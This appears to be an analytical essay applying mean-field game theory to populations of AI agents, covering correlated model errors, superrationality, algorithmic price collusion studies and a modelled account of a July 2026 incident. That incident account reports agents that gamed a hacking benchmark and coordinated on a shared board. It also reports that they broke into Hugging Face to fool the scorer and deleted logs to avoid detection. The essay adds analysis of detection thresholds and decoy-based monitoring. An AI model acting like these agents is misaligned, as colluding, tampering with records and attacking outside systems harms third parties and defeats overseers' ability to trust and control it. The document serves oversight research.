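As N grows, the expected travel time tends to 0.75 + 0.25r. With r = 0, this limit is 0.75, the social optimum. With r = 0.2, it is 0.80, so adding more drivers does not bring the travel time down to the optimum. With r = 1, everyone takes the same road and the travel time is 1, as in the selfish equilibrium.

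The share m varies as much as it would with

N / (1 + (N − 1) r)

independent drivers, and this number can never exceed 1/r. If r is 0.1, a million drivers count as ten. Even if r is only 0.01, so that two drivers match 50.5% of the time, a million drivers count as 100, and the share on the narrow road is typically five percentage points off.

Copies of one model make correlated choices when something they share changes their odds. Running the same model is not enough to make r positive, since r is zero if every copy tosses its own fair coin. Suppose a traffic bulletin leads every copy to take the narrow road with probability 0.7 on half the days and 0.3 on the others, and each copy then makes its own random draw. Then r is four times the variance of the shared probability, or 0.16, and the expected travel time is 0.79.

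If the copies have serial numbers, an overseer can remove the error by sending odd-numbered copies down one road and even-numbered ones down the other.

### A distribution that stays random

Mean-field games represent shared shocks with a term that is the same for every agent:

dX = b(X, a, m) dt + σ dW + σ₀ dW₀.

The mean field m is then the distribution of a typical agent's state given the path of the common noise W₀ so far, so an equilibrium specifies a different flow for each possible path of W₀. Laurière cites theorems showing that the equilibrium policy of such a game is still nearly an equilibrium in a large finite population. The overseer can therefore work out how agents should respond to shocks, but it can't predict m without knowing the shocks.

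Shared shocks of this kind are realistic for AI agents. Graber describes most of the agents that joined the July 2026 attack as short-lived instances of a few models, all receiving the same public signals.

The overseer cannot determine r from a single count, however many agents it covers. If 70% of a million copies take the narrow road today, the share may stay near 70% every day, or the odds may change for all the copies together. To tell which, the overseer needs counts from many days with different shared inputs, such as the bulletin, the instructions or the model version.

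The overseer also needs to measure m while it can still act. In the bulletin example, it can estimate the shared probability to within about 1.5 percentage points from the first 1,000 drivers of the day, which leaves time to redirect the rest. If the agents all act within seconds, the overseer has to reduce r in advance. Using several models could do this, but only if they make different mistakes.

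### How alike language models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

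Models from the same company agreed more, but on Helm this mattered less than accuracy. Agreement was 2.2 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company, and 5.5 points higher with an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated financial markets, where two capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. An overseer who replaces half the copies of one leading model with copies of another may therefore gain less independence than expected.

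Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent judges a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how the sentences in 1,000 pairs were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the same formula as for the drivers, the nine models counted as 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models like them could not raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong in 51 cases, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one.

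*SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data, also found that they amounted to about 2.6 effective votes. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so mixing families helped somewhat. The panel still did better than any single judge.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studied trading recommendations by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, reports the most extreme figure. In one set of results, the correlation between two models being right was 0.96, so the three counted as 1.03 independent voters. Models that nearly always say "buy" will be right on the same days whatever their reasons, so this does not necessarily mean that the three reasoned alike.

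These figures cannot simply replace r in the traffic formula, because they describe errors on questions with a correct answer, and some questions are hard for every model. If drivers' choices had a correlation of 0.39, the expected travel time would be about 0.85.

The evidence on open-ended tasks is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests and scored how similar they were in meaning. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

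Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will look alike on this scale. They found that 20 to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. They also found that newer models compared time to a river in 80.5% of 750 metaphors. Neither paper compares the models with people given the same requests.

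*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that the amount of excess agreement depends on what counts as independent and on which models and questions are included. An overseer should therefore measure r for the decision at hand instead of taking it from a benchmark.

How long agents agree can also depend on their environment. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) found that language models in a simulated freight market agreed strongly on the first day, but whether they kept agreeing depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded to their choices.

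### If a copy expects its copies to choose as it does

In a mean-field game, each agent treats m as fixed because its own choice hardly affects m. But if a million other agents run the same model and face the same decision, an agent might reason that they will probably reach the same conclusion it does. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning *superrationality* in 1983.

On the two roads, such a copy chooses a probability h of taking the narrow road and expects m to equal h. Its expected travel time is h² + (1 − h), which is lowest at h = ½. The copies therefore reach the social optimum without a toll, provided each makes its own random draw.

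A toll of 0.5 would now do harm if the overseer kept the revenue. Each copy would minimise h² + 0.5h + (1 − h), which gives h = ¼, and the average travel time would rise from 0.75 to 0.81. The copies already account for the delay they cause one another, and the toll charges them for it again. If the overseer instead divides the revenue equally among all drivers, the toll and the refund cancel in each copy's calculation, and h stays at ½. A refunded toll therefore works whether or not agents reason about their copies, so the overseer doesn't need to know whether they do.

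The same reasoning can make a dangerous population worse. Suppose that joining an attack reduces an agent's payoff by 0.1 but adds 1 if at least half the population joins. A self-interested agent would lose by joining alone, so there is an equilibrium in which nobody attacks. But copies that expect to act alike would join, because each gets 0.9 if they all join and zero if none does. The overseer therefore could not rely on the equilibrium without an attack for protection.

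One objection is that a copy's choice does not cause the others' choices. If half the drivers are going to take the narrow road anyway, any one driver saves 0.5 by taking it. This argument holds under *causal decision theory*, which leads back to the ordinary equilibrium, where everyone's travel time is 1. *Evidential decision theory* treats a choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, and favours h = ½.

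Copies may also differ in their instructions, memories and tasks. If a copy expects a change in its own h to go with a change only c times as large in m, it behaves like a driver who weights the harm to others by c. As before, a weight of one half achieves almost nine tenths of the possible saving, so a partial connection between copies' decisions could matter almost as much as an exact one.

The argument also fails if copies cannot randomise. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) points out that two copies of a deterministic program with the same input always make the same choice, which is the worst possible result when they need to differ. In the two-road example, all the copies would take the same road.

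Ballestero and colleagues also tested 16 language models on 12 requests, such as naming a city, and collected 50 answers per model to each request. Without an incentive to differ, two instances of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time, compared with 14% for two people. When the instructions promised a reward for differing from another instance, the figures fell to 27% and 4%. The models responded to the incentive, but much less effectively than people did.

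Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy lowered the match rate by only about two percentage points, although the models mentioned the copy and discussed randomisation more often in their written reasoning. Matches fell more, to 8%, when different models were paired, and to 12% between copies when each model listed up to 100 answers and picked one at random.

In these games, both players win or both lose, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would give up a private gain because it expected its copies to do the same. The results are better evidence that copies had trouble acting differently than that they would cooperate by reasoning about one another. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

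### When many agents act as one

*Collusion* means coordinating to gain at someone else's expense. Agents can collude without exchanging messages, for example by watching one another's prices. A mean-field model should treat a colluding group as one major player, however many members it has.

Incentives that work on separate agents can fail when the agents coordinate. In the simplest version of the steering scheme of Widmer and colleagues, where the roads have no other costs or benefits, each driver on the wide road receives 2m − 1 until the split is even, where m is the share of drivers on the narrow road. A colluding population could keep three quarters of its members on the narrow road and take turns collecting 0.5 on the wide one. Each driver would earn an average of 0.125 per round for as long as the scheme lasted. Copies that expected to choose alike could do the same without communicating.

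Separate agents find this hard to sustain because each has a reason to cheat. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a simple model of two sellers. Suppose that each earns 10 per round by colluding and 6 by competing, while a seller that undercuts its partner earns 14 once and then faces competition forever. Collusion lasts only if both sellers value the next round at no less than

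(14 − 10) / (14 − 6) = 0.5

times as much as the present one. If the partner notices undercutting only half the time, this threshold rises to 0.67. Impatience or poor information on either side can therefore break up collusion.

Keppo and colleagues tested this with sellers running a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In each round, a seller saw its own past prices, sales and profits, and usually its rivals' past prices, but not the demand formula. The researchers instructed patient sellers to value future profits and short-sighted sellers to consider only the current round. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. With two sellers, the competitive price was about $1.47 and the price that would maximise their joint profit was about $1.92.

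| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | $1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one without data on its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one running a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% |

Differences in patience or data between agents weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The smaller model learned to follow the larger one's prices. When a language model faced a simple trial-and-error algorithm, their prices never settled and ended only 2 to 8% above the competitive level.

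The table understates how far larger groups priced above the competitive level, because it compares every price with the competitive price for two sellers. Under the same demand formula, the competitive price falls to about $1.33 with four sellers and $1.31 with five. Four sellers therefore charged about 23% more than their own competitive price, the same percentage as two sellers. The five sellers never settled on a common price, but even the lowest price among them averaged about 15% above the competitive price for five.

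### Prompts and enforced rules

An overseer could tell agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini in five runs per condition. Without the instruction, two patient sellers charged 57% more than the competitive price. With it, their price was 29% below the competitive price and close to the cost of the product.

The same approach had almost no effect in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, two firms repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to make, and they could collude by each specialising in one product. Each firm ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairs of firms used the same model and three used different models. There were 90 runs in each of three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and public rules with enforced penalties.

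Under the enforced rules, an ordinary program with fixed thresholds checked public market data for signs of collusion. A second program then issued warnings, followed by fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. It could also suspend firms. Firms could return to good standing by changing their behaviour. In principle, penalties deter collusion when their probability times their size is at least the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earned an extra $100 and a penalty followed a quarter of the time, the penalty would have to be at least $400.

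Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rated collusion from 0 to 4, based on how much the firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. The average was 3.10 without rules, 3.02 with the written ban and 1.82 with enforcement. The most severe level occurred in 50%, 44% and 6% of runs respectively. Enforcement reduced collusion for all six pairs, but the threat alone was usually not enough, as the program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

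Using different models did not prevent collusion. Without rules, mixed pairs averaged 3.2 and same-model pairs 3.0. This fits Keppo and colleagues' finding that differences in patience and information matter more than differences in model size.

The two studies found conflicting effects of prompts against collusion, even with the same model, GPT-5 Mini. The written ban raised its average collusion level from 2.93 to 3.60 in the market with two products, whereas a similar instruction ended high prices in the other study. The task may explain the difference. A seller can avoid the appearance of collusion by charging less, but a firm that specialises in the product it makes more cheaply may not recognise this as dividing the market. So an overseer can't assume that a prompt that works in one market will work in another.

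The advantage of enforcement may also be smaller than measured. The detector used the same kinds of measurements as the final score, so the firms may have learned to avoid triggering it rather than to stop colluding. Firms under the enforced rules also received a notice every round about their status and how to improve it, while the written ban never changed. Their total profit was 16% lower than without rules, but fines account for an unknown part of the drop.

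Enforcement also depended on knowing which firm to fine. Agents that can restart under new names could therefore escape escalating penalties unless the overseer holds their operator responsible.

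## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident as a mean-field game

Nearly all the agents in the July 2026 incident were copies of two AI models, an internal OpenAI research model (about 95%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. OpenAI's own account is *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In October, Graber used METR's public data to model the agents' decisions to join the attack as a mean-field game.

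### What happened

On 8 July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent worked in isolation and had to retrieve a secret piece of data, or flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another on an internal server. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

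Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some had read in the benchmark's paper that a correct flag counts only if a judge confirms that the agent obtained it in the intended way. Because they expected the scorer to reject their flags, much of the work on the board went into finding a way to fool it.

Some agents began looking for clues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and on 11 July hundreds of them helped break into its systems. Of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it.

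The attack could not have improved the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they obtained their flags, and they could have passed with the flags they already had. Many of the runs stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July.

### When joining pays

Graber models an agent that already has the correct flag. Let p be the probability it assigns to the scorer checking how it got the flag. If the agent does nothing more, it expects to pass with probability 1 − p. If it attacks, it may find a way to alter the record of what it did, and would then be sure to pass. It expects this to happen at a rate of r per hour, the *reach* of tampering. It also expects someone to catch and fail it at a rate of h per hour. Altering the record raises its chance of passing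 by p, and getting caught costs it the 1 − p it had, so an hour of attacking pays if

p × r > (1 − p) × h,

or equivalently if p > h/(h + r).

Suppose r is 0.1 and h is 0.05, which makes the threshold one third, and the agent has ten hours left. If p is 0.5, attacking raises its chance of passing from 50% to 63%. If p is 0.2, attacking lowers the chance from 80% to 70%.

The agents affect one another because a general method for altering records would help every agent on the board. The more agents attack, the sooner one of them should find such a method, which gives the others a reason to wait. In this model, at beliefs near the threshold, each additional attacker therefore makes attacking less attractive. This differs from a bank run, although hundreds of agents joining within a day may resemble one.

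An agent may also care about helping the others. If it gives their benefit a weight w, its reach becomes

r = r₀ + w × a × M.

Here r₀ is the rate at which an agent can alter its own record, M is the share of all agents on the board, and a is the rate at which the agents would find a general method if all of them attacked. With N agents, each attacker adds a/N to the rate of finding a method, which would help the MN agents on the board, so N cancels. At its fullest, the board had 572 of the 1,206 agents in the data, so M was 0.47. If r₀ is 0.1, a is 0.2 and w is 0.5, r rises to 0.147 and the threshold falls from 33% to 25%.

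Graber proves that if p is at most h/(h + r), with r at its largest value, nobody attacks in the only equilibrium. An agent with such a belief never expects to gain from an hour of attacking, and attacks by others can only give it more reason to wait. If p is above h/(h + r₀), every agent attacks at some point before its run ends. In the example, nobody attacks if p is 25% and everybody does if it is 34%. Between those values, the outcome depends on how much of its time on the board each agent spends while the board is full.

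The theorem assumes that every agent on the board has seen the correct flag and believes that seeing it leaves a permanent trace, so solving the task honestly can no longer help. It also assumes that the agents share one belief that never changes, receive their scores only at the end, and can't leave the attack once they join. The last assumption is nearly right, since only 28 of the 684 attackers with recorded joining times stopped early.

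### Three levers

An overseer can prevent the attack by lowering p or r far enough, or by raising h far enough.

To lower p to zero, the overseer has to convince the agents that nobody will check how they got their answers. An agent with a correct answer is then sure to pass, so it doesn't attack, whatever r and h are. But the evaluation then can't detect cheating. As long as agents can reach the record, a more credible check gives them more reason to tamper. In one of Graber's numerical examples, the share of agents that attack rises from zero when p is 0.20 to about two thirds at 0.28 and 100% at 0.40.

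OpenAI's evaluation had a high p but no check, so it had the drawback of a credible check without the benefit. Making the scorer follow the published rules would not have prevented the attack in this model, because agents act on what they believe about the scorer. It might have made matters worse, since tampering could then have raised the agents' scores.

The overseer can lower r to zero by keeping the record where agents can't alter it, alone or together. No agent then attacks at any p below 1, as long as agents see some risk in attacking. This requires security work, such as storing logs outside the agents' systems and giving each agent only the permissions it needs, but the evaluation remains credible. Graber acknowledges that the guarantee of no attacks is nearly true by definition, because altering the record is the only benefit of attacking in the model. The formula is more informative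 about partial measures. With h at 0.05, for example, cutting r from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the threshold from 33% to 83%.

The model depends on how much reach the agents think they have, so a secure record protects the overseer only if they know it is secure. Even then, they may not act on that knowledge consistently. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents tried to delete local logs in case it helped, even though they had worked out that a scorer would probably not use those logs. A secure record also does not remove the agents' other motives. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 89 wanted solutions to their tasks or private examples of earlier attempts. An agent that had not yet seen its flag could use those without altering anything.

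An h of at least p × r/(1 − p) deters agents with a given p. If r is 0.1, this threshold is 0.1 per hour when p is 0.5 and 9.9 per hour when p is 0.99. At 9.9 per hour, agents must expect to be caught in about six minutes on average. The overseer can raise h by planting decoy passwords that no legitimate task uses, so that any attempt to use one sets off an alarm.

Detection has to be real as well as believed, and the overseer must know p and r to judge how much detection is enough. Agents that see others attack for days without consequences will presumably lower their estimate of h, although Graber's model doesn't include such learning. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, when agents reasoned about altering their transcripts, the goal was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. This suggests that they gave little thought to human investigators, but nobody has measured the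 risk they perceived.

### Fitting the model to the data

METR's timeline covers the 1,206 agents that used the message board and gives the times when 684 of them (57%) joined the attack. For 32 hours from the afternoon of 9 July, about 22% of the agents on the board at any time were attacking. That share then rose over about 13 hours to 92% and stayed there until most of the runs ended. The 92% is much higher than the overall 57% because many agents had finished their runs before the rise without joining.

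Graber put the agents' actual arrival and departure times into the model and searched for parameters that would reproduce six features of the attack. Four are in the table. The other two are the hour when half the agents on the board were attacking, and how much more time attackers had left to run on arrival than non-attackers. Every version in the table except the original model also takes as given when agents announced six discoveries that made the attack more effective.

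| Version | Ever joined | Attacking before the surge | Attacking after the surge | Most joining in one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual data | 57% | 22% | 92% | 100 |
| Original model | 54% | no steady share | 71% | 309 |
| Discoveries given, one shared belief | 58% | no steady share | 100% | at least 260 |
| Discoveries given, news spreads slowly | about 55% | no steady share | 88–90% | 55–85 |
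| Discoveries given, beliefs differ | 56–58% | 21–23% | 76–80% | 77–150 |
| Discoveries given, beliefs differ, no interaction | 58% | 21% | 83% | 117 |

The original model got the total and the timing of the surge about right, but it did not produce the steady 22% in any of the 3,454 cases in which the calculation converged. Its agents shared one belief, so they tended to cross the threshold together and too many joined at once. The model's typical error in the cumulative share of joiners was 5.4 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for an S-shaped curve that had three fitted parameters and was not based on any theory.

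Graber next tried to explain the surge within the model by letting the attackers' own work increase r. This failed because nobody makes discoveries until someone attacks, and agents that expect a discovery would rather wait for others to make it. When r depended on a single discovery, the discovery typically came 11 hours after the surge it was supposed to cause. When r increased gradually instead, the main increase came about 20 hours late. Some versions seemed to match several features at once, but most of these matches disappeared when Graber repeated the calculation in 15-minute steps instead of hourly ones.

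These attempts still showed that the prospect of a discovery can't start an attack but can keep one going, even when beliefs are far below the level needed to start one. A measure that an overseer could use to prevent an attack may therefore be too weak to stop one that has begun.

Supplying the discovery times fixed the timing, but with one shared belief, nearly all agents still joined at once. Letting the news reach agents at different times spread out the joining, but only differences in belief produced the steady 22%.

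In the version in the table's last row, h is 0.001 per hour, and r starts at 0.0001 and doubles with each discovery, so the threshold h/(h + r) falls from 91% to 83%, 71%, 56%, 38%, 24% and finally 14%. Roughly, an agent that is 95% sure of a check attacks from the start, one that is 50% sure joins after the fourth discovery, and one that is 10% sure never joins. In the fitted distribution of beliefs, about a fifth of the agents start above 91%, which produces the steady share before the surge. About 15% stay below even the final threshold, which keeps the share after the surge below 100%.

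The agents in this version don't expect to benefit from one another's attacks and don't care about helping one another, so each decides alone, though all react to the same public discoveries. The version's typical error is about two percentage points, and it matches every feature except the share attacking after the surge, for which Graber required at least 85%. In the data, 48 of the 565 agents on the board late on 11 July were not attacking. Of these, 39 had never joined and nine had joined and then stopped, which the model does not allow.

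This resembles the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 account of crowds, in which people with different thresholds join one after another as a common signal grows stronger. Mean-field theory helped Graber find the explanation, but its final version does not need a mean field.

### A few discoverers and many followers

The model takes the discoveries as given because a few agents made them, not the whole population. Graber estimates that about a dozen agents ran the key experiments and directed others, and about a hundred reproduced the results and packaged them for the board. About 700 then used them in the attack. At least one discovery came from an agent running a search that another agent had requested.

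The agents had unequal influence. Wijk and colleagues report that one agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, either directly or through other agents. The eleven most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped running by early 12 July, when activity on the board fell sharply. But many other agents stopped at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much losing the coordinators mattered.

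An overseer watching only the share of attackers on 10 July would have seen a stable 22% and had no reason to expect 92% the next day. Graber's model would not have predicted when the surge would happen either, because it doesn't predict discoveries. If the overseer had known the distribution of beliefs, they could have used the model to calculate how many more agents would join if r doubled again.

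Predicting the discoveries as well would require a model with major players. Graber knows of none in which a major player influences the others through a lasting public breakthrough that affects when they join. In practice, an overseer might do better to watch for messages that announce breakthroughs or assign work to many other agents, even if very few agents send them.

The followers were not fully exchangeable either. In the busiest hour, 25 of the 100 agents that joined were acting on a direct assignment from another agent. If agents with assignments joined earlier than others with the same arrival time and remaining run time, personal influence mattered among the followers too. Graber could not check this because the public timeline doesn't record assignments.

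### How much weight the fit can bear

Graber developed the successful version by repeatedly correcting the model on the same data it was meant to explain. For most of the revisions, Graber wrote down predictions before running the calculation, and some were wrong, so the model was at least able to fail. But Graber had no second incident to test it on. Even after Graber allowed beliefs to differ, only 21 of 1,296 parameter combinations did better than the S-shaped curve. That comparison also favours the model, because only the model was given the times of the six discoveries.

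Agents that all held the same belief but saw different risks could have produced much the same pattern, so the success of the model with differing beliefs does not show that the agents' beliefs differed. Whether an agent attacks depends on how p/(1 − p) compares with h/r. If two agents have the same reach, one with a p of 1/2 and an h of 0.05 is therefore as close to the threshold as one with a p of 2/3 and an h of 0.1.

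This matters for choosing an intervention, because announcements about the scorer would do little if the agents already agreed about it. The agents had different tasks and read different messages, but nearly all of them ran on copies of one model, so it would be somewhat surprising if their beliefs varied as much as the fit requires.

What counts as attacking is also uncertain. The steady 22% began almost 20 hours before any agent found a working Hugging Face password, so much of the early activity was presumably preparation. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct when individual actions happened, and relied heavily on AI agents for their analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and made errors that took some time to catch.

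In the versions with the discoveries supplied, attackers had more time left when they arrived than other agents did. This matches the data, where the median was 26 hours for attackers and 7 hours for the others, even though Graber never fitted this feature. But the match is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because agents with longer runs were more likely to be present when the surge came, and a fifth of all the runs ended within the same 15 minutes. Among agents on the board at the same moment, attackers and non-attackers had almost the same amount of time left.

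The threshold and the three levers follow from the inequality and do not depend on the fit, so they are useful wherever agents attack to alter a record and weigh that benefit against the risk of getting caught. The incident supports the first condition better than the second, because the agents' interest in the scorer is well documented but the risk they perceived is not.

The transcripts could provide a more direct test. If the last version in the table is right, about a fifth of the agents on the board should have been nearly certain that the scorer would check their work, and between a tenth and a fifth should have doubted it. Graber did not have access to the transcripts, but METR or OpenAI could count how many agents expressed each view and see whether the more confident ones joined first.
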